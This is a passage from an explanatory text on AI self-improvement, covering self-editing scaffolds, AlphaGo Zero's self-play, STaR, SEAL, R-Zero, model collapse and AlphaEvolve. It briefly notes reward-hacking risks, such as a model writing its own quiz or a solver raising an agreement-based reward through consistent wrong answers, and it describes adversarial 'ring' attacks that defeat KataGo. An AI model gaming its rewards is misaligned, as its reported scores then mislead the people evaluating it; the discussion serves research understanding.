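A better scaffold can get much more out of the same weights. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on one attempt. If it makes five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A scaffold that can identify a successful attempt, perhaps by running the program's tests, would therefore solve the problem about 83% of the time. But more attempts don't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem. Tools and memory can change that by giving the model information it lacked, though the model must still be able to use it.

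With the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting scaffold, three different models each solved about a fifth of the SWE-bench tasks, so the crude tools were holding all of them back. With the improved scaffold, they scored 33.0%, 50.0% and 59.5%. The scaffold was no longer the main obstacle, and differences between the models affected the scores more. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying model limits their system. It limits the search as well as the final score, because the same fixed model has to propose and code each new feature.

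*The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) explains that an agent that edits its own code improves more slowly, or stops improving, once it has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish. If two versions both solve every task, their scores don't show which is better. Harder tests can remove this limit, but they don't add anything to the model's weights.

Zhang and colleagues did not update the model because of the cost, but they suggest that future agents could do so by rewriting their own training scripts. SIA, a 2026 system by Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, revises the scaffold around an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and trains the model's weights in the same loop. According to the summary in *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* (2026), combining the two kinds of change achieved gains that neither achieved alone. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran the loop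 and gave the feedback, so SIA is a case of one model improving another.

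## AlphaGo Zero and learning from its own games

Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its code but not its weights, AlphaGo Zero kept the same code throughout training and changed only its weights. The AI company DeepMind announced the program in October 2017. Its weights started as random numbers, and by the end of training it was probably the strongest Go player in history. All of its training data came from games it played against itself, a method called self-play.

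In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. DeepMind had first trained the program to imitate human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without human games and given little more than the rules.

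### How search improves on a first guess

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network with two outputs. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each possible move (the 361 points and passing) and a value v between −1 (the player to move will certainly lose) and 1 (that player will certainly win). Both outputs are meaningless when the weights are random, and even after training they are only a first guess, made without looking ahead.

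Monte Carlo tree search does the looking ahead. It runs 1,600 simulations for each move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. A simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search hasn't examined before. The network evaluates that position, and the search uses the result to update the average value of every move along the line. To decide which move to follow at each point, the search picks the one with the highest score:

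score = Q + k × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the network gave it, N is the number of simulations that have already tried it, and k is a constant. The second part of the score favours moves with a high P and a low N. It shrinks as N grows, so Q eventually matters most.

Suppose a position has three sensible moves. Move A captures a stone and looks natural, but the opponent has a strong reply a few moves later. The table shows the search after 100 simulations and at the end, using made-up numbers and with k set to 1.

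| Move | Network's probability (P) | Visits after 100 simulations | Average value (Q) | Score | Visits after 1,600 simulations | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 60 | 0.0 | 0.10 | 112 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.30 | 36 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 1,472 | 0.92 |
| C | 0.10 | 4 | −0.1 | 0.10 | 16 | 0.01 |

Move A got most of the early visits because the network gave it a higher probability. Once the simulations found the strong reply, A's average value fell, and nearly all the later visits went to B. With search, the program therefore plays B instead of the network's first choice.

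*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that a shallow search mostly repeats the network's initial preference and so gives the network little to learn from, while a very deep search takes too much compute per training example.

### How the network learns from the search

The program plays both sides of a game this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. For every position it saves the shares of visits, written π, and the result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to lower this loss:

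loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the network's forecast of the winner. The second term multiplies the logarithm of each of the network's move probabilities (p) by that move's share of visits and adds up the results. It is large when the network gave a low probability to a move the search preferred. The third term is the sum of the squares of all the weights (θ), multiplied by 0.0001. It discourages large weights, which helps keep the network from memorizing particular games.

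Suppose the player in the example won and the network's value for the position was 0.1. The first term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The second is −(0.07 × log 0.60 + 0.92 × log 0.30 + 0.01 × log 0.10), or about 1.17. Without the third term, the loss is 1.98. If training moves the probabilities to 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05 and the value to 0.3, the loss drops to about 1.00.

The network computes its probabilities from a raw score for each move, and the slope of the second term with respect to each raw score is p − π. For A, B and C, this slope is 0.53, −0.62 and 0.09, so gradient descent lowers the raw scores of A and C and raises B's. Without the search, the target would be the network's own probabilities, so p − π would be zero for every move and the network would learn nothing from this term. AlphaGo Zero can learn from its own games because the network with 1,600 simulations chose the moves in them,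 and it plays better than the network alone.

The result z brings in information from outside the network. A single result is a noisy label, since a player can lose from a good position, but the noise averages out over millions of positions. Better values make the next search more accurate, and better probabilities let the search run fewer simulations on bad moves.

### The training runs

Playing, training and testing all ran at the same time:

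1. The best version so far played games against itself, in batches of 25,000.
2. The training process drew 2,048 positions at a time from the latest 500,000 games and updated the weights.
3. After every 1,000 updates it saved a new version, which played 400 games against the current best.
4. If the new version won more than 55% of them, it took over the job of generating games.

A new version no better than the old one would pass this test only about one time in 50. Each version that passed was a successor in the full sense, because its predecessor had produced the latest training games and then lost a match to it.

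The program also needed variety, or it would have played nearly the same game repeatedly. For the first 30 moves of each game, it picked moves at random in proportion to their visits, so it would have played B 92% of the time and A 7%. It also added random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so every legal move had some chance of being tried.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, treats stability as the main problem of self-play. The training data change whenever the player does, so a program can forget how to beat its older selves or keep cycling through the same strategies. Silver and colleagues saw neither problem. Their first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After three hours the program captured stones greedily, as human beginners do, and by 19 hours it showed a grasp of territory and of which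 groups would survive. It discovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, but later preferred previously unknown variations. Surprisingly, it was slow to understand ladders, long zigzag chases that people learn about in their first lessons.

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0 under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match. It ran on one machine with four of Google's AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

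A second run also started from random weights, with a network twice as deep, and produced 29 million games in 40 days. The final version beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used nearly the same algorithm but had first learned from human games, and it had won 60 out of 60 online games against top professionals. Silver and colleagues also rated the programs on the Elo scale, using games with five seconds per move. A lead of 200 points on that scale means winning about 75% of games.

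| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Search adds 2,130 Elo points to the finished program's rating, so even after 29 million games the network hadn't learned everything the search could find. But its weights held much of what had once taken a search, since the network alone, playing the move it gives the highest probability, is almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan was with a full search on 176 graphics chips.

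For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the network trained by self-play for three days (54.3% against 49.0%), yet the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours of training. Imitation can hold a learner near the level of the people it copies. Silver and Hassabis (2017) described the program in *AlphaGo Zero* as its own teacher, no longer limited by human knowledge.

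### Why the loop could run without people

Nobody intervened in either run, which was possible largely because of Go's rules. They are exact, so the program could work out the position after any sequence of moves without trying it in the world. The rules are also a perfect verifier, because they determine the winner without a human judge whom the program could persuade or whose taste it could exploit.

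DeepMind could also generate games quickly. The three-day run finished about 19 games a second. If a typical game lasted 200 moves, at 0.4 seconds each, about 1,500 games were in progress at any moment.

The search is the least common of these advantages. Many tasks have clear rules and a reliable way to check results, but few have a general procedure that turns extra computing time into better answers at every skill level, from random play to beyond the best humans. Chess and the Japanese game shogi do, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applied AlphaZero, a more general version of the method, to both.

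### What people still wrote

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that they built into AlphaGo Zero. The program had the rules, a scoring method and a limit of 722 moves per game. Its network was structured to fit a square grid. It also used the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game to turn each training position into eight.

AlphaGo Zero was given very little knowledge of Go, but people contributed far more knowledge of machine learning. They designed the search, the loss function, the schedule for lowering the learning rate, and the rule that a new network had to win more than 55% of its games against the current best network to replace it. They also chose to use an automatic optimizer to tune the search settings.

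Silver and colleagues tested these choices by training four network designs on the same set of self-play games. A residual network, a design from image recognition in which layers add corrections to their input, was over 600 Elo points stronger than AlphaGo Lee's older design. Using one network for both moves and values, instead of two, added about another 600. Together these two human decisions added roughly 1,200 points, slightly more than the gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master.

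AlphaGo Zero could not have made either change. Gradient descent altered only its weights, so it learned from the millionth game by the same algorithm as from the first. Each version played Go better than the last and therefore produced better data, but no version was any better at designing a learning process. People still had to make those improvements. KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu released in 2019, learns in much the same way, but Wu's changes to the training process made it far more efficient than earlier open versions of the method.

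### The ring that KataGo could not see

KataGo is far stronger than any human in normal play, but it has a weakness that a human can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. With about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, at which it is much stronger than the best humans. At ten million simulations per move, which can take an hour on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

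The attacker is a poor player, and human amateurs beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring from outside. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes how KataGo passes up many chances to save the ring and keeps predicting a win long after the position is lost. It often puts its chance of winning above 99% until one move before the capture.

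Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick from the game records. Without a computer's help, Pelrine beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games, and even won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Beating KataGo at ordinary Go is much harder. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won a three-game match against it two games to one in July 2026, as 권 (2026) reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, but he had two free stones and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. The two stones were worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

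In theory, idealized forms of self-play end in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but a real run covers only the positions that come up when a program plays itself. If both sides misjudge rings of stones, neither tries to capture one, and neither loses a game because of the mistake. The program can't learn about the mistake from these games, even though every winner is recorded correctly. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) notes that AlphaZero's method starts every game from an empty board. This makes the problem worse.

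The natural remedy is to include rings in the training games. From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training, the attacker won 47% of games with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence further and tried two more. In one, the attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other used a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly, instead of KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

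| Defence | New attack | Simulations per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Last attacker in the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

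Each defence made the known attacks much less effective, and the arms race combined with more search nearly stopped one of the new attacks. Defending against a fixed attack also took little computation. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Still, a determined attacker got past every defence, usually with another kind of ring. An attack on the December 2023 version of KataGo used no ring. It won 91% of games at 512 simulations per move by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

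Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because the transformer had the same weakness and playing against a copy of itself gives a network little reason to explore. They don't rule out that a deeper transformer or another design would do better. Missing examples can explain why KataGo originally misjudged rings, but not why nine rounds of practice failed to fix the problem. To a person, the new rings are hardly different from the old ones and no harder to handle. The networks seem to have learned to recognize particular rings without learning the general idea that a ring can run out of empty points.

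A more varied set of opponents might help. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar trained against a league of different players, and Tseng and colleagues suggest similar methods for Go, though they did not test them. Training against many opponents takes more computation than training against one, and someone still has to decide what kinds of opponent to include.

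## Language models that write their own training data

AlphaGo Zero could learn from its own games because the rules of Go determine who wins. No such rules determine whether a paragraph of reasoning is sound, but many questions have a known final answer, and a program can compare a model's answer with it without judging the reasoning. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used such checks to train a language model on reasoning it had written itself. Two systems from 2025 gave the model a larger role in its own training. SEAL trains a model to write better training data, and R-Zero has the model invent the questions as well as answer them.

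### Keeping the reasoning that reaches the right answer

STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, began with GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. Zelikman and colleagues gave it thousands of questions with answers but no worked solutions, plus a handful of examples of step-by-step reasoning. Each round had five steps:

1. The model reads the examples, then writes reasoning and an answer for every question.
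2. The program keeps the reasoning that ended in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, it sees the right answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads there. The program keeps the successful attempts and removes the hint, as if the model had managed without it.
4. Gradient descent fine-tunes the original GPT-J on everything kept.
5. The fine-tuned model starts the next round.

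In an invented problem, a shop has 4 boxes of 12 pens and sells 15, and the model must work out how many are left. The right answer is 33. The table shows four responses the model might write.

| Reasoning | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 12 = 48, and 48 − 15 = 33 | 33 | Kept |
| 4 × 12 = 46, and 46 − 15 = 31 | 31 | Discarded |
| 4 × 12 = 58, and 58 − 15 = 33 | 33 | Kept, although two mistakes cancel out |
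| With the hint "33": there were 4 × 12 = 48 pens, and selling 15 leaves 33 | 33 | Kept, without the hint |

The filter checks only the answer, so it doesn't catch mistakes that cancel out. When Zelikman and colleagues made the model's attempts more random to get more data, more right answers came from wrong reasoning, and the model's written steps for addition problems gradually became nonsense. Multiple-choice questions have a similar weakness, since a random guess among five options is right a fifth of the time.

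Each round of fine-tuning starts from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting (learning the quirks of the training set). Each successor therefore trains on data from its predecessor but doesn't inherit its weights. Flaws in the predecessor's output can still pass to the successor through that data, but damage to the weights doesn't build up from round to round.

Zelikman and colleagues tested the method on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

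| Version of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, shown examples of reasoning | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA this nearly matched the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. The GSM8K score was nearly double that from training on answers alone, but it was still poor. The model solved so few of the maths problems that its training set never covered more than about 29% of them, and hints accounted for only half a percentage point of that.

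GPT-J improved most at addition. It at first got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. One round of training with hints raised this to 32%, and after 16 rounds the model got 89.5% of sums of one- to five-digit numbers right, compared with 76.3% for a version trained on answers without working. When training later included longer numbers, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, which were longer than any it had practised.

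STaR works only if the model can already solve some of the problems. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start improving this way, even on addition. Hints partly solve this, but when a hint gives away the answer, the model may contrive an explanation to fit it. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) identifies such shortcuts as a serious obstacle on very hard problems, where the model may not produce even a partly correct solution.

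A gentler kind of hint shows the model the start of a worked solution and lets it finish. In *AutoScaffold* (2026), an AI teacher adjusts how much of the solution a small student model sees. At one point, the student failed every attempt at 575 of 2,560 problems and passed every attempt at another 156. It learned nothing from either group, because this kind of reinforcement learning compares good and bad attempts at the same problem. Earlier in training, the teacher had raised the share of the solution shown from 25% to 45% or 50% for problems the student always failed. The student then solved more than half of those problems at least once.

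### SEAL and the model's own study notes

STaR used a fixed rule for making training data. Its model got better at solving problems, but it was not rewarded for writing text that was good to learn from. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a system that adds this reward.

In SEAL, a model writes a "self-edit", which is text that specifies the model's own training data and sometimes settings such as the learning rate. The name is a little misleading, because an ordinary fine-tuning run, not the model itself, uses this text to update the weights.

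In the main experiment, the self-edits were study notes on short passages. Suppose a passage reports that a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work and replaced a ferry. The model might note that construction began in 1924 and that people crossed by boat before 1932. Training on these notes would make it easy to answer a question about when the work began, which would be hard for a model that had memorized only the original sentence.

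Training the note-writer involves two nested loops. For each of 50 passages, the model (Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights) writes five sets of notes. The inner loop fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model on each set and quizzes the copy without showing it the passage. The outer loop keeps the notes that led to the best score for each passage and fine-tunes the model to write notes like those. This filter is like STaR's, except that it selects notes by how well a copy does after training on them. Zweiger and colleagues also tried two standard reinforcement-learning methods, but training was unstable.

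The copies exist only for the quiz. What lasts from one round to the next is a model that writes better notes.

After two rounds, they tested the model on 200 new passages with 974 questions. They had it learn the passages either separately or all together in a single training run. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly without the passage in view.

| Training data | One passage at a time | All 200 passages together |
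|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the untrained model's notes | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and SEAL's notes | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone did almost nothing, which makes the gain from notes more notable. With one passage at a time, SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, is 0.7 points, or about seven questions out of 974, and is best treated as a tie. Its 4.4-point lead with all the passages together is more convincing. But GPT-4.1 had no training in writing notes for Qwen, and in that test even the untrained Qwen's notes did slightly better than GPT-4.1's.

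The wording of the instruction also mattered a great deal. All the results in the table come from asking for a list of implications. When Zweiger and colleagues instead asked the untrained model to rewrite the passage in several ways, it scored 49.4%, higher than SEAL's 47.0%. Changing one sentence written by a person raised the score by 9.7 points, compared with 7.3 from two rounds of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning still helped with the better instruction, raising the score to 55.6%, and it raised scores for all five instructions they tried, by 2.5 to 11.4 points.

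In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let a newer model, Qwen3-8B, write the instruction itself and choose its own training settings. Its best score was 45.1%, compared with 50.3% for the human-written instruction to rewrite the passage. The model's proposals quickly became similar. An archive of its best and worst earlier instructions helped for a while but could also make the proposals converge faster. The archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, kept weaker agents available as parents. Cheong and colleagues suggest rewarding novelty directly.

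In SEAL's second experiment, a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, chose its own training settings for puzzles from ARC. In each ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The model chose from a menu of options: whether to create extra examples by rotating or flipping the grids, how high to set the learning rate, how many times to go through the examples, and whether the loss should cover all the text or only the answers. It practised on 11 puzzles, then wrote five self-edits for each of eight new ones, 40 in all.

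| Method | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No weight update | 0 |
| Self-edits before reinforcement learning | 20 |
| SEAL | 72.5 |
| Best settings chosen by people | 100 |

After training, 29 of the 40 self-edits succeeded, compared with eight before. However, Zweiger and colleagues picked puzzles that this small model could solve with good settings, so the results don't show how it would do on ARC as a whole. One human-chosen configuration worked for all eight puzzles, so the model may have learned a single good configuration rather than how to fit settings to each puzzle.

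Checking a self-edit takes a complete fine-tuning run and a quiz, about 30 to 45 seconds for these small models, whereas a program can check a maths answer in a fraction of a second. Zweiger and colleagues tested every set of notes three times, so one round took 50 × 5 × 3 = 750 weight updates and about six hours on two H100 chips. People also had to supply the quiz questions. Zweiger and colleagues propose having the model write its own questions while it can still see the passage, but this would give it an obvious opportunity for reward hacking.

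Forgetting is a more basic obstacle to a model that keeps updating itself. When SEAL learned eight passages in sequence, its scores on the earlier ones fell gradually but didn't collapse. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that models forget much less if fine-tuning also includes text like their pre-training data, and that a model can write this text itself if it has spare capacity. Most of those experiments used models with 46 million weights or fewer, and only one reached a billion, so the remedy is promising but unproven for large models.

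### R-Zero and questions without an answer key

STaR needed questions with answers, and SEAL needed passages with a quiz. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) designed *R-Zero* to need neither. They made two copies of a base model. One, the Challenger, writes maths problems, and the other, the Solver, tries to answer them.

The two copies take turns. First, the Challenger trains for five steps to write problems that the current Solver finds hard but not hopeless. The Solver answers each problem ten times, the most common answer counts as correct, and p is the share of attempts that gave it. The Challenger's reward is:

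reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

If five of the Solver's ten attempts agree, the Challenger's reward is 1, but if nine agree, it falls to 0.2. The Challenger also loses reward for writing similar problems in the same batch. It then writes 8,000 new problems, and the program keeps those on which three to seven of the Solver's attempts agree. The Solver trains on these for 15 steps, with a reward of 1 for matching the most common answer and 0 otherwise. In the next round, the Challenger trains against the improved Solver.

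Huang and colleagues ran three rounds on each of four base models. The scores are averages over seven maths tests and three tests of more general reasoning.

| Base model | Maths before | Maths after | General before | General after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 49.9 | 26.3 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 | 53.7 | 32.0 | 34.5 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 29.3 | 7.5 | 11.1 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 38.5 | 11.7 | 23.0 |

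The improvement in general reasoning is surprising, since the Challenger wrote only maths problems. "Zero data" in R-Zero's full title refers only to the training after pretraining. The base models had already learned from enormous amounts of human text, and people instructed the Challenger to write problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve.

About a third of the total improvement doesn't depend on the Challenger's training, since problems from an untrained Challenger raised the four-billion-weight model's score from 42.6 to 45.0.

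The process also becomes less effective over repeated rounds. Huang and colleagues used two stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini, to check how often the Solver's most common answer was right. The table shows results for the four-billion-weight model through a fourth round. The scores come from a separate analysis, so the figure for round three is slightly below the main result.

| Round | Maths average | Answers GPT-4o judged right (%) | Answers Gemini judged right (%) |
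|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 79 | 71.0 |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69 | 56.2 |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63 | 48.8 |
| 4 | 46.5 | not reported | 42.2 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. Each new Challenger wrote harder problems, and the Solver's vote was less reliable on them. By round three, Gemini graded about half of the answer key as wrong.

The wrong answers can't fully explain the decline. The smallest model Huang and colleagues tested, with 0.6 billion weights, peaked after one round, when 70.6% of its answers were right, while the four-billion-weight model was still improving with 48.8% right. The researchers suspect that training only on self-made data also narrows what a model produces and amplifies its biases. Using separate models to write and solve the problems matters too. When a single model did both, it peaked after one round, and by the third only 33% of its answers were right.

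Several groups have tried to identify what is missing from this kind of training. *R-Diverse* (2026) points to problems that are less varied than they appear. R-Zero's penalty compares only the wording of problems within a batch, so the Challenger can return to old themes in later batches or reword problems that require the same reasoning. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) examines whether the problems are valid. When the Solver's answers split evenly, the problem may be at the right level of difficulty, or it may make no sense.

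*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) rewards the Challenger for problems on which several solvers disagree, including one from a different model family. One extra round of this training raised the average score on three sets of competition maths problems by 1.3 points over R-Zero. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that evolves together with the Challenger and Solver.

Another option is to check answers outside the model. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model sets and solves programming tasks, and a computer runs the code to find the right output. This prevents wrong reference answers, but it doesn't guarantee a better result. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, R-Zero had the higher maths average on all four base models, although Absolute Zero did better on general reasoning with OctoThinker-3B. A model may improve more by training on the kind of task being tested, even if some reference answers are wrong,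 than by training on another kind where they are all right.

### When training on model output makes models worse

R-Zero's decline fits a general worry that successors may get worse when they learn from their predecessors' output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call this problem model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Each generation learns from a finite sample of the previous one's output, so rare cases gradually disappear, and later generations add errors of their own.

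Rare information disappears first because a finite sample can miss it. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 documents for its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the successor cannot learn the fact, and neither can any later generation that trains only on the successor's output. A common fact will almost certainly appear in the sample. Shumailov and colleagues prove for simple statistical models that all variety eventually disappears if the sample size stays fixed and the process repeats endlessly.

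They also tested a real language model, OPT-125m, which has 125 million weights. Fine-tuning it on Wikipedia articles reduced its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity measures the uncertainty in a model's predictions, so lower is better. A perplexity of 34 is equivalent to choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. The fine-tuned model then wrote a continuation for each 64-token block of the training text. The next generation trained on those continuations, wrote its own, and so on.

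Perplexity on real articles rose over the generations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about architecture, with some muddled dates. The ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalizing repetition didn't help and doubled the perplexity.

These conditions were harsh because the generated text wasn't checked and, in the main experiment, no original articles remained after the first generation. The method for writing continuations also favoured likely text, which probably sped up the loss of unusual material. In a second experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance declined only slightly. That experiment used twice as many passes through the data, which may also have affected the result, but later work supports the conclusion that keeping some original data limits the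 decline.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) dropped the assumption that each generation's output replaces the earlier data. When the output was added to the original data and all earlier output instead, collapse no longer occurred. The original data become a smaller share of the total but never vanish, so each generation can still learn what its predecessor missed. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) instead uses a verifier to select the synthetic data, and argues that this selection can prevent collapse if it is good enough.

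The review *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, however, argues that collapse persists in larger models and that even a small share of synthetic data can cause it. The disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse. Under one definition, errors grow without limit from one generation to the next, and keeping the original data prevents this. Under a stricter one, a model has collapsed if extra synthetic data helps less than extra human data would. A model that improves with each generation, but more slowly than it would with fresh human text, has collapsed only under the stricter definition.

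By these standards, STaR is fairly safe because it checks every answer, keeps the same human questions, and restarts from the original weights. SEAL's notes stay close to passages written by people, and a quiz tests whether the notes help, but SEAL's repeated updates can still erase earlier learning. R-Zero is the least safe of the three because it has no fixed set of human problems and no outside check on its answers.

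Agreement is a poor substitute for such a check because a model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) compares the two kinds of reward in programming tasks. Under the agreement-based reward, an answer that matches 12 of 16 attempts (itself included) earns 0.75 whether it is right or wrong, so a solver can raise its reward by making the same mistake more consistently. Under the other, a program runs the code, and only the right output earns a reward.

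### More ability or more reliability

A model that trains on its own data without collapsing may still learn nothing new. A higher score might mean that it can solve problems it never could before, or that it now solves on the first attempt problems it used to solve only on the fiftieth.

Researchers try to separate these by letting a model attempt each problem many times and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeds. Suppose a test has two problems, and before training a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero, because the model now always reasons in the style that suits A.

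| Average score on A and B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt each | 16% | 45% |
| 128 attempts each | 96% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers solved more problems than their base models with one or a few attempts at each, but fewer with many attempts, such as 128. This held across several model families and tests in maths, programming and visual reasoning. The base models could already produce the kinds of reasoning the trained models used. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, could add new patterns of reasoning from a stronger teacher, which a model that learns only from itself doesn't have.

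R-Zero's results fit this account. Training the same four-billion-weight model on maths problems with correct human-supplied answers gave an average of 50.6, barely above R-Zero's 49.9. If invented problems with a half-wrong answer key work almost as well as real problems with correct answers, the training probably draws out skills from pre-training more than it adds to them. *SARL* (2026) supports this too. It rewards the structure of a model's reasoning without checking the answer, and in one comparison it improved maths scores by 11.9%, against 11.1% for training on correct answers.

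Other results suggest that the limit isn't fixed. The full title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) continues "Beyond the Base Model", which is the opposite of the 2025 finding. A curriculum orders problems so that each prepares the model for harder ones. STaR's model learned addition similarly when it had no hints, mastering sums of one length before it made progress on the next. STaR's improvement from almost no correct two-digit sums to 89.5% accuracy over all lengths is hard to describe as only a gain in reliability, although the right answers in the data contributed a lot.

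The most direct test, in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026), starts with maths problems on which a model failed all 128 attempts. The paper's system, SOAR, combines features of SEAL and R-Zero. A teacher copy of the model writes practice problems, a student copy trains on them, and the teacher earns a reward only if the student improves on the hard problems. The teacher can therefore earn rewards without solving the hard problems itself, as long as its practice problems help the student progress towards solving them.

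SOAR needs a lot of computation to get this evidence. In *CompassPlay*'s (2026) reimplementation, each step of the teacher's training required 16 short training runs, and twenty steps took 109 GPU-hours. *GASP* (2026) notes that the reward can also be sparse or noisy when the target problems are extremely hard, since the teacher learns nothing from a student that still solves none of them.

Failing a task 128 times doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability, because it might succeed on the thousandth attempt. But for most practical purposes, a model that needs thousands of attempts can't do the task, so training that reduces that to a few changes what the model can be used for.

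Reliability also matters more in long tasks. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a 20-step task without a mistake about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it does so about 82% of the time. Training could produce that improvement without teaching the model any new kind of step. The successor would still be more capable, and it could produce correct solutions to longer problems for the next round of training.

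## Agents that improve the training recipe

In STaR, SEAL and R-Zero, a model influenced its successor through data and, in SEAL's case, a few settings. People wrote the training program, but an AI agent can rewrite that too. The work suits agents because a training run produces a number, such as the loss or the time taken, that an agent can use to judge whether its change helped.

### AlphaEvolve and a faster Gemini

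Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced an agent that improves programs by trial and selection. It keeps a database of programs with their scores and repeats four steps:

1. Pick some of the better programs and put them into a prompt.
2. Have Gemini, Google's language model, propose changes. A fast version, Flash, covers a wide range of ideas, and a more powerful one, Pro, adds depth.
3. Run each changed program and score it automatically.
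4. Add the new programs and their scores to the database.

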